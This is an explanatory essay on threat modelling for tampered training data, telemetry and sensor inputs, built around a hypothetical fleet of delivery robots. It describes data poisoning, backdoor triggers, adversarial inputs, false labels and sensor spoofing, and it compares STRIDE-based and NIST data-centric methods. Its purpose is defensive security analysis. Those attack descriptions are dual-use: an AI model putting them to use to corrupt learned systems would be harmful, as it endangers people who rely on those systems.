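# Threat modelling for tampered training data, telemetry and sensor inputs in machine learning systems

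## How data shape a learned system, and what threat modelling is

In machine learning, a training algorithm uses examples to fit the rules that turn an input into an output, so nobody writes those rules by hand. A *learned system* is a model made this way, together with the sensors and data pipelines that feed it. An attacker who can alter the examples can therefore alter the system's behaviour without changing its code. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand security agencies, makes the same point.

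Threat modelling is a software security practice for finding such openings early. It produces a *threat model*, a structured account of what someone could attack, who might do it, how, and what the owners do about it.

### Training, retraining and use

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, divide a model's life into a training stage, in which the model learns, and a deployment stage, in which it makes predictions about new data. In supervised learning, each training record pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, the right answer, such as "kerb". The model is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer lies from the label, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters that make the average loss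 over all N records as small as it can:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

In training, only the records define what a kerb is. If they pair photographs of kerbs with the label "flat pavement", the best-fitting parameters will label kerbs as flat pavement, even though the algorithm has worked correctly.

In use, θ stays fixed and the model computes f(x; θ) for each new x. Retraining repeats the fitting on newer records. Developers often pre-train a model on a very large dataset to learn general patterns, then fine-tune it on records from the task they care about.

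A hypothetical fleet of 200 delivery robots shows where data enter a learned system. The robots drive along city pavements using cameras, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A vision model identifies what is in the camera images. The company pretrained it on a public list of web images and retrains it every week on 50,000 images from the fleet, or 250 per robot. An outside contractor labels those images. A second model predicts motor faults from *telemetry*, the measurements (such as motor current and temperature), logs and status reports that the robots send automatically.

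These data come from very different sources. Strangers put the web images online, and the contractor's staff supply the labels. The telemetry comes from unattended machines in the street, and the live sensor readings depend on whatever is in front of the robot. Telemetry is both training data and live input, because the fault model is trained on last month's readings and then applied to today's.

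Suppose a robot comes to a kerb. Light from the kerb falls on the camera's transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. In most sensors, circuits then amplify the signal, reduce its noise and convert it to numbers, according to a review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). The vision model labels those numbers "kerb". Planning software combines the label with the robot's estimate of its own position and picks a path, and a controller turns the wheels. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a separate review also headed *SoK*, find this chain of perception, localisation, planning and control in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones.

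The robot also uploads a copy of the image for training. The company's software picks it as one of the week's 50,000 and sends it to the contractor, who outlines and labels the kerb and returns the image to the training store. At the weekend the training algorithm uses it, along with the other 49,999, to adjust the parameters, and engineers test the new model and send it to all 200 robots. By the next Tuesday, a photograph of one street has slightly affected how every robot treats every kerb. The record of where the image came from and of every change to it since is its *provenance*. The NSA guidance recommends fresh verification and validation each time new data enter a model, which for this fleet means every week.

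### Tampering, and what only looks like it

*Tampering* means deliberately changing data, or the physical scene or signal that the data record, so that the learned system behaves as the attacker wants. It takes three forms, which differ in when and where the attacker acts.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with the data from which a model learns. Changing some xᵢ or yᵢ in the formula changes θ. A false label added on Wednesday can affect the whole fleet the following week, and keep affecting it until somebody finds the cause and repairs the model. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker, is present in the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

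An *adversarial input* is an input x that an attacker alters while the model is in use so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker can change the pixel values in a file or fix a printed pattern to a real bollard. Because the attack doesn't change θ, the robot recognises the bollard again once the pattern is removed.

*Sensor spoofing* also happens during use, but one step earlier, at the sensor. The attacker manipulates the physical signal so that the sensor gives a false reading. Xiao and colleagues describe the aim as producing measurements that look legitimate but are wrong. In one of their examples, laser light modulated with a voice can make some microphones output a recording of speech that nobody spoke. They leave physical adversarial examples out of their review because those exploit no weakness in the sensor. That suggests a practical test for the robots, which is whether the sensor's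 output is accurate. With a patterned bollard, the camera captures the scene accurately but the model misreads it. False laser pulses aimed at the lidar make it report an object that isn't there, and improving the model's accuracy on genuine readings would not correct that report.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, uses "jamming" only for interference that degrades or blocks a signal. A jammed satellite receiver may give no position, which is usually easier to notice than the plausible but wrong position that a spoofed receiver gives.

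Researchers classify these attacks in different ways. *SoK* (2026), a review of the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, lists adversarial perturbation, data poisoning and signal spoofing as separate types. Zhang and colleagues distinguish physical attacks on sensor hardware from adversarial attacks that manipulate sensor data. They add that, in both cases, a false reading does harm only if comparison with the other sensors and the downstream modules fails to expose it. The types can also overlap. Because the fleet's images return as training records, a patterned bollard can be an adversarial input when a vehicle first sees it and later become part of a poisoning attempt.

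Bad data often arise without an attacker, as when a tired labeller marks a kerb as pavement or mud covers half a lens. The wrong record looks the same and has the same effect on training whether or not someone intended it, but intent changes how likely the record is to occur. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article that introduced many programmers to Microsoft's method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random still matters for security, because an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it. The fleet's ordinary rate of labelling mistakes is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile labeller could do.

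Drift is harder to tell from tampering. It is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data that reach a working model, away from those of the data it learned from. For example, leaves fall, shops put out new signs, and the city brings in a type of scooter that no training image contains. The NSA guidance treats the resulting loss of accuracy as natural and expected, and offers the rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

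The speed of a change is a weak test for tampering. The guidance's own examples of drift include an upstream switch from miles to kilometres, which would show up overnight without an attacker. The first snow of the winter would change almost every camera image in a morning. An attacker who has read the same guidance can also make changes slowly. A fast change is a reason to investigate, but what the company can then find out depends a good deal on the provenance records it has kept.

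### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the practice as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". In other words, people draw the system and use the drawing to look for problems. Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, helped establish the four questions that now organise most of this work. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) lists them: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

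The usual answer to "What are we working on?" is a *data flow diagram*. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists its parts: processes, which change or redirect the data they receive; data stores; external entities, which are outside the owner's direct control; and data flows, the arrows that connect the rest. In the fleet's diagram, the contractor is an external entity, the collection of labelled images is a data store and the weekly retraining is a process. Hernan and colleagues tell the modeller to be suspicious of data that appear from nowhere. If the diagram shows labelled images in the store but no arrow leading in, it has left out the contractor, which is one of the likelier sources of trouble.

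Such diagrams date from the 1970s. The Shostack + Friends Blog describes trust boundaries as the critical later addition. A *trust boundary* is a point where data pass from a less trusted party or place to a more trusted one, usually drawn as a dashed line. One runs between the contractor and the training store, and another between the public web and the company's computers. Hernan and colleagues observe that trust depends on the job, since people who trust a dentist with their teeth would not ask the dentist to change their spark plugs. The company might reasonably trust the contractor to outline kerbs but give it no means of releasing a model to the robots.

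For a learned system, the diagram has to extend further upstream than programmers are used to. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's reviewers to include training data stores and the machines that host them, and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and their provider. A *software threat model*, begun during design, starts with a program's components and connections and identifies weaknesses in them. A *data-centric threat model* starts with particular data and covers where they come from, where they go, who can change them and what happens if somebody does.

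The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open, and beginners tend to miss entire types of threat. STRIDE, a mnemonic from Microsoft, is meant to prevent this. The team considers six categories of threat for each element of the diagram. The descriptions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the middle column gives the security property that each threat violates, following Hernan and colleagues.

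| Category | Property at stake | Example from the delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: making a false claim of identity | Authentication | Someone with a stolen key uploads images under the identity of one of the robots |
| Tampering: changing data without authority | Integrity | An intruder in the training store relabels kerbs as flat pavement |
| Repudiation: doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A labeller alters labels through a shared account and says a colleague did it |
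| Information disclosure: leaking data to people who should not have them | Confidentiality | An outsider reads stored images that show faces and front doors |
| Denial of service: crashing or overloading a system | Availability | A flood of junk traffic stops the week's images from arriving before retraining |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | A contractor's account, meant only for labelling, gains the right to release a model |

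Two of these terms cause confusion. Spoofing in STRIDE concerns identity, whereas sensor spoofing concerns a false physical signal. Tampering in STRIDE means unauthorised modification of data. Putting a sticker on a bollard modifies no file and needs no password, but it is tampering in the wider sense that learned systems require. Hernan and colleagues give an example in which an attacker deletes an entry from a list so that a salesperson cannot register sales. They call this tampering, accept that it could also be denial of service, and advise readers not to worry about the terminology. Recording the threat matters more than classifying it. Microsoft also acknowledges that STRIDE does not replace thinking like an attacker and can miss serious design flaws.

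An entry on that list needs some detail to be useful. Analysts often add it by breaking the attacker's route into segments called *attack vectors*, each with a source, some malicious content and a component that processes that content. For a hostile labeller, the source in the first segment is the contractor, the content is false labels, and the component is the program that imports labels.

Shostack gives four possible answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. To mitigate the risk from the hostile labeller, the company could have a second person check a sample of the labels. Bringing the labelling in-house would eliminate the contractor's access, though the company's own staff could then do the same harm. The company could also transfer part of the cost by writing liability for bad labels into the contract,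 or decide that the danger is small and accept it, preferably in writing. Shostack defines threat modelling to exclude the repair work, because including it makes the exercise look slower and more expensive than it is. The modelling can end once the team has recorded the threats and somebody is tracking them.

In the manifesto, the last question is whether the team did a "good enough" job, a wording that suits organisations just starting out. Shostack prefers "good", by which he means both effective and efficient, and he worries that "good enough" draws attention away from the long run. Neither version includes a way to measure quality. Hernan and colleagues conceded in 2006 that there was no well-established way to do this for a threat model, and that even if every part of a system withstands a given threat, the system may fail once the parts are joined. A team can still check simpler things.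 For the fleet, it can check whether the contractor and the public image list are on the diagram, whether each threat has an owner, and whether, after a year, outside testers and incident reports are turning up fewer problems that were missing from the threat model.

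## What software and data-centric threat models each reveal

In security, "detect" can mean finding a threat in a design, which a team can do on paper before deployment, or noticing an attack that is under way. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, lists "Identify" and "Detect" separately among the six core functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Threat modelling finds threats in a design, though it can also expose gaps in a team's ability to notice attacks. Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's reviewers to ask how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data. A team that realises it wouldn't know has learned something about its design without any attack taking place. What a team learns from threat modelling depends a good deal on what it includes in its diagram of the system.

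### NIST's draft guide

*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016; NIST SP 800-154) describes data-centric system threat modelling, a method that starts from the particular types of data to be protected within a system. The guide distinguishes software threat modelling, which is done during design, from system threat modelling, which aims to improve the overall security of a system already running.

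Software and data-centric threat models therefore differ in both timing and subject. For a learned system, the difference in subject remains, but the difference in timing mostly disappears. The delivery company, for example, changes its vision model every week while the robots are at work, so it is designing and operating the system at the same time.

The guide is a draft from March 2016, and NIST does not seem to have finalized it. NIST took comments until April 15, 2016, and said in a note dated January 23, 2025 on the guide's page that it "plans to finalize this publication". In May 2026 the page still listed only the draft. A company can use the method today, but the details may change.

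Souppaya and Scarfone's most useful idea for learned systems is their definition of a vulnerability as any trust assumption about people, processes or technology that somebody can violate to exploit a system. Programmers usually use the word to mean a bug. Under the broader definition, assuming that a contractor labels kerbs honestly is a vulnerability, even if every program the company runs is free of bugs.

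The guide uses the three-part attack vector from the opening section and calls the part that handles the malicious content the processor. The processor can be a person. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker phones a user and talks them into giving up a password. The attacker is the source, the conversation is the content and the user is the processor. A full attack usually needs several vectors. Once false labels pass through the company's import program, the training store becomes the source of the next vector, with the mislabelled images as the content and the training algorithm as the processor. A release server then sends a model with altered parameters to the robots. Every program along this route works as intended, so a search for bugs would not find the attack.

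The method has four steps, shown here with the fleet's labelled images as the data to protect.

1. *Identify and characterise the system and the data of interest.* The guide recommends a narrow choice, such as one set of data on a few closely related machines. The team lists the authorised locations of the data: in storage, in transmission, in the memory of running programs, at input and at output. It records how the data move between these places and who may access them, and decides how much confidentiality, integrity and availability each matter. For labelled images, integrity would come first.
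2. *Identify and select the attack vectors.* There are usually too many to study, so the team may keep those that look likeliest or most damaging. False labels from the contractor would surely be among them.
3. *Characterise the security controls for mitigating those vectors.* For a second check on a sample of labels, the team would estimate how much false labelling it would stop, what it would cost and how far it would delay retraining.
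4. *Analyse the threat model.* The team compares the controls and decides which of them reduce the risk enough to be worth their cost, for which the guide suggests a simple scoring scheme.

Souppaya and Scarfone present these steps as principles that any sound data-centric method should include, not as a replacement for other methods.

### Unchanged, authentic and true

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost, either by accident or without authority. Shirey adds that the term concerns only the data values themselves, not whether the information they represent is correct or whether their source deserves trust.

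For training data and telemetry, it helps to consider separately whether a record is unchanged, whether it came from its stated source, and whether its content is true.

A computer can test whether a file has changed since it arrived. When an image arrives, the company calculates a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and stores it somewhere safe. If the file's hash is different a week later, the file has changed. The quality of the test depends on the technique. Shirey gives the example of a single parity bit, which detects a change to an odd number of bits but misses a change to an even number. Even a good hash detects only changes made after it was calculated, so an image that was wrong on arrival will pass every later check.

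Shirey calls the second property data origin authentication, the corroboration that data come from their claimed source. A robot can sign its telemetry with a private key that only it holds, and the server can check the signature with the matching public key, because nobody without the private key can forge a correct signature. This property depends on the first, since nobody can verify the origin of data that someone has altered on the way. Shirey also notes that the data may have originated at any time in the past, so a genuine reading from March could still carry a valid signature in June.

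The third property is harder to test because the evidence lies outside the record. A hash can show whether a file has changed, and a signature ties a message to the holder of a key, but checking whether a picture labelled "flat pavement" shows a kerb requires examining the picture. To check whether a motor was at 60 degrees, the company needs a second thermometer or other independent evidence.

Data can have some of these properties without the others. A signed and unaltered label can be false, and a stranger posing as a robot can send a correct motor temperature. If the contractor mislabels 500 of the week's 50,000 images, all 50,000 files can still pass the hash check and come from the right account. The company can trace the false labels to that account, but it has to look for them first.

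### Five cases from the fleet

The table applies both kinds of model to five cases. Its software model is a diagram of the company's programs, data stores and connections, with outsiders drawn as external entities. A team without special training in machine learning applies STRIDE to each element. The data-centric model, as defined in the opening section, traces each set of data to its origin.

| Case | Property that fails | Software threat model | Data-centric threat model |
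|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters an image file in the training store | The record is unchanged | Finds it, as tampering with a data store | Finds it, because the store is on the data's path |
| A stranger sends motor readings under a robot's identity | The source is who it claims to be | Finds it, as spoofing | Finds it, by asking who can supply telemetry |
| Someone replaces a listed web image on the site that hosts it | The content is true: the image no longer matches its description on the list | Tends to miss it, because the company downloads from the right site and stores the file intact | Finds it, if the trace goes back to the host |
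| The contractor supplies false labels | The content is true | Tends to miss it, though it may find that a labeller could deny having sent a label | Finds it, as a trust assumption about someone who can change the data |
| Someone puts a deceptive object in the street | None for the photograph, which is accurate; the model's reading of it is false | Tends to miss it, because the street is not a component | Finds it, if the trace goes past the camera to the scene |

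These results follow from the rules of the two approaches, not from measurements of what real teams find. An experienced analyst with a plain component diagram might well think of all five.

Two of the cases do not fit the three properties neatly. The replaced web image changed after somebody compiled the list but before the company downloaded it. Whether the first property fails therefore depends on when the comparison starts, and a company without a hash from the list's compilers can only start from its own download. A deceptive object, such as a patterned bollard, can yield an unaltered, authentic and accurate photograph. A check on the record alone would pass it, so the team also has to consider how the scene will affect the model's output.

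### Why component diagrams tend to miss the last three

This is partly because a team applying STRIDE element by element does not consider all six threat categories for every element. Jaal and Bahsi's *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, which applies STRIDE to a remote patient monitoring system, notes that only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. It also faults an earlier study for representing its machine learning model as an external entity, which excluded significant threats such as tampering from the analysis.

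The fleet's image host and labelling contractor are external entities, so a team that draws them correctly runs into the same limit. The team asks whether someone could impersonate the contractor and whether the contractor could deny sending a label. It also asks about tampering on the arrow between the contractor and the training store, but only whether someone could alter the labels in transit. Nothing in the routine leads the team to ask whether the labels were already false when the contractor sent them.

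Trust boundaries can have a similar effect. In the healthcare study, Jaal and Bahsi treat elements that share a boundary as trusted, and they leave an element out of the search if it exchanges no data across a boundary. This saves a lot of work. For the fleet, it means that analysts examine the contractor's delivery closely. But if the training store and the training algorithm are in the same trusted zone, analysts may not examine the later flow between them, where the false label does its damage.

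The remaining difficulty is that some sources of data are not components. Jaal and Bahsi's diagram is fairly detailed, with two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and twenty-five data flows. They left out the design stage, which includes checking what data are available, because experts can do that work without well-defined data flows. Labelling is one task within a single "data engineering" process, since they assume that the owner does everything in-house. The patient appears as a user who reads results and changes settings through a phone app, although the three sensors measure the patient's body.

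These choices are sensible for their case, but if the delivery company made them, it would overlook the decision to use a public image list, the contractor's separate role and the street in front of the camera.

### Does machine learning need a new view of trust boundaries?

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues headed the first part of their guidance "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries". They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because it had no standard detections or mitigations and developers depended on uncurated public datasets.

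One example in the guidance closely resembles the replaced web image. A company collects oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the site by SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into an input that the site fails to check. The attacker can then poison the company's training data at will without touching the company's own computers. Under the guidance, reviewers should therefore look beyond their own organisation and find out who can contribute to the data and whether a provider could report a break-in to its customers. They should also work out how they would attack their own data sources if they wanted to harm a competitor.

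Adam Shostack, replying in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), welcomed the work but doubted that much of it was new. He thought that asking whether a team trains on user-supplied inputs, for example, amounts to asking whether it drew a data flow diagram that includes the training data. The advice on trust boundaries puzzled him. He took it to mean that there are boundaries where training data come in, which he saw as a reason to track the full set of boundaries rather than to view them differently.

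Shostack supported the case for diagrams with an example from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a companion document from Microsoft. An attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal, which according to the document takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because someone who has altered a copy of the image still needs permission to write it back to the hospital's image store.

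That is a good argument about files, but it does not apply to images captured on the street. An attacker with no access to the company's computers can put something in front of the robot's camera, and the robot will photograph it, sign the image and upload it. A diagram would show this attack only if the team had already thought of the street as a source of data. Shostack similarly concedes that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks (adversarial inputs) unless the analysts had special training.

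The two sides also fit the new attacks into the old categories differently. Shostack describes the altered X-ray as tampering. Marshall and colleagues look for a "traditional parallel" to each attack. They compare two of their four kinds of perturbation attack to remote elevation of privilege, since the attacker may now control the model, and the other two to a temporary denial of service. They compare targeted poisoning to a computer on which an intruder has hidden a Trojan, a malicious program that lets the intruder stay on the network. The older vocabulary can therefore describe these attacks once someone knows about them, but it doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of them.

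Shostack's position holds up fairly well for the replaced web image. The public web was always across a trust boundary from the company, and a team that traces the images back to their hosts has a good chance of seeing the problem. The contractor is a harder case because an ordinary STRIDE pass doesn't cover whether the labels are true, even though the fleet's diagram already includes the contractor and the boundary around the training store. Microsoft's guidance closes that gap with a small addition to the older method. It tells the team to assume that the provider is already compromised, which changes what they look for once the diagram is finished.

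Shostack's complaint about timing is also persuasive. Microsoft's long list of review questions suggested to him that a security adviser would turn up just before a project went live. He rewrote several of the questions in the future tense and added one about what the team will do to take on each new data source. That may be the most useful question for a company that retrains every week, because its sources can change long after the first design review.

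The disagreement has continued. Microsoft (2026) says that traditional threat models fail to account for data poisoning, and that AI removes the separate trust zones the company's older security process relied on. The Shostack + Friends Blog, in announcing a May 2026 training course, still describes new threats and controls as building on existing ideas.

Much of Microsoft's recent argument concerns systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that such a system receives instructions and other text in a single stream, so hostile text can act as a command. The fleet's vision model takes no commands from its images, and its trust boundaries are still fairly easy to draw. The claim that trust boundaries have dissolved is therefore weaker for this model than for a chatbot that reads email.

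In practice the two camps recommend similar work. On the same page, Microsoft advises teams to start by mapping where untrusted data enter the system, and to record which external sources it takes in and under what trust assumptions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document data flows and trust boundaries during design, and still refers readers to the 2019 guidance. Shostack could reasonably describe all of these steps as diagramming.

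### Where NIST's method stops

A team that followed SP 800-154 exactly might not get all the results in the table's last column. When NIST (2016) announced the draft, it defined the practice as modelling attack and defence "for selected data within a system", so the first step lists authorised locations inside the system. Taken strictly, that scope does not cover a compromised host further upstream.

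This approach suits data an organisation already holds and wants to protect, such as a personnel file, but the fleet can receive harmful data through an approved route. A listed web image is hosted upstream on a stranger's server, so the third case would fall outside the model. The model may list the contractor's staff among the people with authorised access, which would cover a dishonest labeller but not an intruder on the contractor's own computers who could produce the same false labels. The deceptive object may also fall outside the model, because the pavement isn't an authorised location and, on a strict reading, the data begin at the camera.

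Souppaya and Scarfone nevertheless supply most of what a team needs to go further. If a vulnerability is a trust assumption that somebody can violate, then the assumption that a web address still serves the image the dataset's compilers saw is a vulnerability, wherever the server is. Their three-part vector can likewise begin with a stranger's website or an object on the pavement.

The company can adapt the approach by treating the source in the first segment as outside the system and recording its assumptions about that source. It may be unable to secure the web host, but it can decide whether to accept the image. The guide's preference for a narrow scope also needs some care. Under a narrow scope, the company would need separate threat models for web images, labelled fleet images, telemetry and live sensor readings. It would also have to check where these models meet, because live readings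 can return as training records.

### What a data-centred model leaves out

If the company only traced its four sets of data, even perfectly, it would still know little about the quality of its own code. For example, the program that turns a motor command into wheel movement might accept commands from any device on the same wireless network. Someone could then drive a robot into the road without falsifying any training images, telemetry records or sensor readings. A software threat model includes that program and the connection to it, so the team has a reason to ask who can send it commands.

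Some code flaws can go unnoticed even though they lie directly on the data's path. Marshall and colleagues describe a customer who finds a vulnerability in a common open-source component and uploads specially made training data to break into the service through it. In the fleet's case, the component could be the library that opens image files. The picture might show an ordinary kerb with an accurate label, so an analyst concerned with whether records are true would not object to it, although opening the file could give the attacker control of a server. NIST's concept of an attack vector covers this case, since the library is a processor, but finding the flaw requires knowledge of the program rather than of where the picture came from.

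A data-centric model can also miss some attacks that cause loss of service. NIST's method counts availability among the objectives for the chosen data, so a model of the labelled images could include an attack that stops them arriving before the weekly retraining. It would probably leave out attacks on the service that lets staff halt a robot remotely, the login system and the server that dispatches deliveries, because none of the images pass through them. If any of these fails, the robots may be stranded or out of control even though the training data are intact. A software model covers these services if the team has drawn them, and STRIDE's denial-of-service category prompts the team to consider each one.

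A data-centric threat model can also omit permissions. In the opening section's STRIDE table, a contractor's account meant only for labelling gained the right to release a model. A data-centric threat model of the labels would show that the contractor can change them, but it might easily omit the release right, which concerns the model and not the labels.

Jaal and Bahsi observe that an attack on a model often depends on an ordinary break-in first. To copy a model by querying it repeatedly, an attacker may need to get around the access controls that limit the number of queries. An intruder who wanted to alter the fleet's labels might likewise start with a flaw in the login page of the training store. The software model would include the login flaw and the data-centric model would show why the altered labels matter, so the two models need to use the same names for the store, the accounts and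 the flows.

NIST's *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025), a later draft on protecting genetic information, combines the two views by analysing risks both to a system's components and to the transfers of data between them. The delivery company could reasonably trace each set of data first and then examine every program the data passes through. A separate pass would cover the programs that no trace reaches, starting with the motor controller and the remote stop.

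## Mapping where the data come from and who can change them

A data-centric threat model starts with an inventory of everything a model learns from or reads, and who can change each item. Adding arrows to show how the data move turns the inventory into a data map. A company usually collects far more data than its models use, so starting at the model and tracing backwards saves work.

### Working back from the model

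1. *List what each model uses.* The team goes through the programs that train, test and run the model, and notes every file and live feed they open. Starting weights and test images belong on the list, though few people think of them as incoming data.
2. *Follow each item back.* The team finds out which person or program wrote the item, and what that program had read. It carries on until it reaches the original author or a physical scene that a sensor recorded. A web address is not the end of the trail, because somebody put the file there.
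3. *Record who can write to the data at each stage.* This means everyone who could change them, whether or not that is their job. It includes the accounts that programs use. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the automated pipelines that train and release models, warns that a single misconfiguration can lead to compromised credentials and poisoned training data.
4. *Record when somebody captured the data, who labels them and how each program transforms them.*
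5. *Record whether a reference copy or hash exists.* The entry should give the date of the hash and say exactly what it covers.
6. *Record which models the data reach,* and whether they train the model, test it or feed it live.
7. *Draw the trust boundaries.*

Transformations are easy to lose track of. Under the NSA guidance, owners who permanently resize, crop or flip an image should store the result as a new entry and document the changes. Temporary changes leave no such entry. For example, the training program in Embrace The Red's *Husky AI*, a security blogger's account of building a small classifier that recognises huskies, crops and flips images as it runs. The program and its settings are the only record of those changes, so they belong on the map.

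The outermost trust boundary is the surface of the sensor, which for the robots means the camera lens, the lidar window and the satellite aerial. Anyone in the street can tamper with what reaches these surfaces. The company already has boundaries at the web hosts and the contractor, and it needs another where user feedback comes in. The NSA guidance applies the same security standards to user feedback as to training data. A single fleet image crosses two of these boundaries, once at the lens and again when it returns from the contractor with a label.

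### The fleet's map

The delivery company's first attempt might look like this. The details are as hypothetical as the fleet.

| Data | Who can change them | When captured | Labels and transformations | Reference copy or hash | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene, laser light, satellite signals | Anyone in the street or within range | Continuously | No labels; sensors turn them into numbers | None | Vision model and position estimate, live |
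| Fleet images | Anyone who can alter the scene; anyone holding a robot or its key; upload and selection accounts | All week; 250 kept per robot | Contractor labels them; software compresses and selects them | Hash on arrival | Vision model, weekly training |
| Image labels | Contractor's staff and administrators; import program's account | One to four days after the image | Import program converts the format | None | Vision model, weekly training |
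| Customers' problem reports | Anyone with the delivery app | After a delivery | Customer describes the problem; software moves the matching images up the queue | None | Choice of training images |
| Listed web images | The list's compilers; each site's owner; anyone who buys a lapsed web domain | Often years before download | Descriptions come from the list; software resizes the images | Hash from the company's own download | Vision model, pretraining |
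| Pretrained weights | Engineers; training program's account | Once, after pretraining | No labels of their own; they carry over what the web images taught | Hash from the day of pretraining | Starting point for the vision model |
| Evaluation images and labels | Engineers; contractor | Last spring | Contractor labelled them; engineers corrected some | Hash, but no record of who chose the images | Release decision for each vision model |
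| Motor telemetry | Anyone who can reach the motor or holds a robot's key; server account | Every second | Mechanics' repair records supply the labels; server averages by the minute | None from before the averaging | Fault model, training and live |
| Calibration files | Workshop technicians; update account | At assembly and after repairs | No labels; robots apply the files to their readings | Factory copy, out of date after the first repair | Both models, indirectly |
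| Time stamps | Anyone who can set a robot's clock or imitate the satellite signal | With every record | Server converts them to one time zone | Server's own arrival time | Matching of readings to repairs |

Filling in the table identifies people the company may never have counted as data sources. The mechanics in effect label the training data, because the fault model learns from motor readings paired with their repair records. Customers cannot upload images, but their reports affect which images the contractor sees.

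Labels should have their own row in the map because a different set of people can usually change them. The Husky AI project collected about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 other pictures through Microsoft's Bing image search and sorted them into folders, and the training software reads each folder's name as the label. Anyone who can move a file between folders can therefore relabel a picture without altering it. A later post, Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, considers storing a hash of each image as a check. A hash of only the picture would still match after the move, so the map should record what each hash covers.

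False labels can do a lot of damage even when the images are genuine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a pedestrian detector in their paper on *SecMLOps*, a framework for building security in throughout a model's life. They left the images unchanged but gave each pedestrian label a 10% chance of having its centre moved to another object, such as a tree or a streetlight. The detector's miss rate for reasonably large and visible pedestrians, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms, rose from 9.9% to 21.7%. A set of defences reduced it to 12.8% under attack, but raised it from 9.9% to 11.4% when there was no attack. These figures come from one detector and one dataset, so they are weak evidence of how much the delivery fleet would be affected, but they are a good reason to treat labels as a separate input from the images.

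Teams can also overlook evaluation sets, since no model learns from them. Jaal's (2024) master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, gives validation data a separate arrow. Jaal reasons that tampering with these data would not make the model malfunction directly, but could cause needless retraining and reduce the staff's trust in monitoring. More seriously, Jaal notes, false validation results could keep a poor model in use. That would be the main danger for the fleet, because the evaluation images decide which model goes out to 200 robots. The table also shows that the same contractor labelled both the training and evaluation images. If its staff consistently mark a certain kind of kerb as pavement, the model will learn the mistake and then pass a test that contains the same mistake.

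A calibration file holds the numbers that turn a sensor's raw output into a measurement, such as the angle of a camera on its mount. If somebody changes that angle in the file, the robot misjudges where everything is, even though each image is intact. Time stamps matter most to the fault model. If a robot's clock is a week slow, the software may pair a healthy motor's readings with a repair from a different week.

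The provenance of pretrained weights includes the data used to train them. The delivery company did its own pretraining, so it can trace the weights back to the list of web images. A company that downloaded its weights would have to rely on the supplier for this information. The NSA guidance advises such companies to track the training data in each model's lineage, ask the developer for assurances about those data, and be cautious about using a model without such assurances.

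### How live readings become training data

Images of the street scene feed into the weekly training set, although the two have separate rows. Suppose that on Tuesday somebody fixes a patterned board to a bollard and passing robots mistake it for open pavement. Forty robots pass it, and the software keeps five images from each, for a total of 200, or 0.4% of the week's 50,000. The board is gone by Wednesday, but a week later all 200 robots in the fleet run a model trained on those images, including the 160 that never passed the board.

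What the model learns depends on the label. If a labeller marks the bollard correctly, the model gains 200 useful examples and may resist the pattern better next time. The loop prolongs the deception only if the label is also wrong. This could happen because the pattern fools the labeller, or because a labeller in a hurry accepts an outline generated by the current model.

Some designs have no human at the labelling step. In the pedestrian detector that Zhang and colleagues studied, a pretrained vision-language model produces "pseudo labels" for the kinds of object in a scene, so people don't have to label them by hand. If the fleet worked this way, a pattern that misled the labelling model would also put a false label into the training data. The map would also need an arrow from that model's weights to the labels, since anyone who could change the weights could change what the detector learns.

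How long the effect lasts depends on where each retraining starts and which images it uses. If the company starts from the pretrained weights every week and uses only the latest images, the effect of one week's bad images should end when the next model is deployed. If the company starts from last week's model or keeps old images in the training set, the effect can last much longer. The map should record which method the company uses, which an engineer can probably find out in a few minutes.

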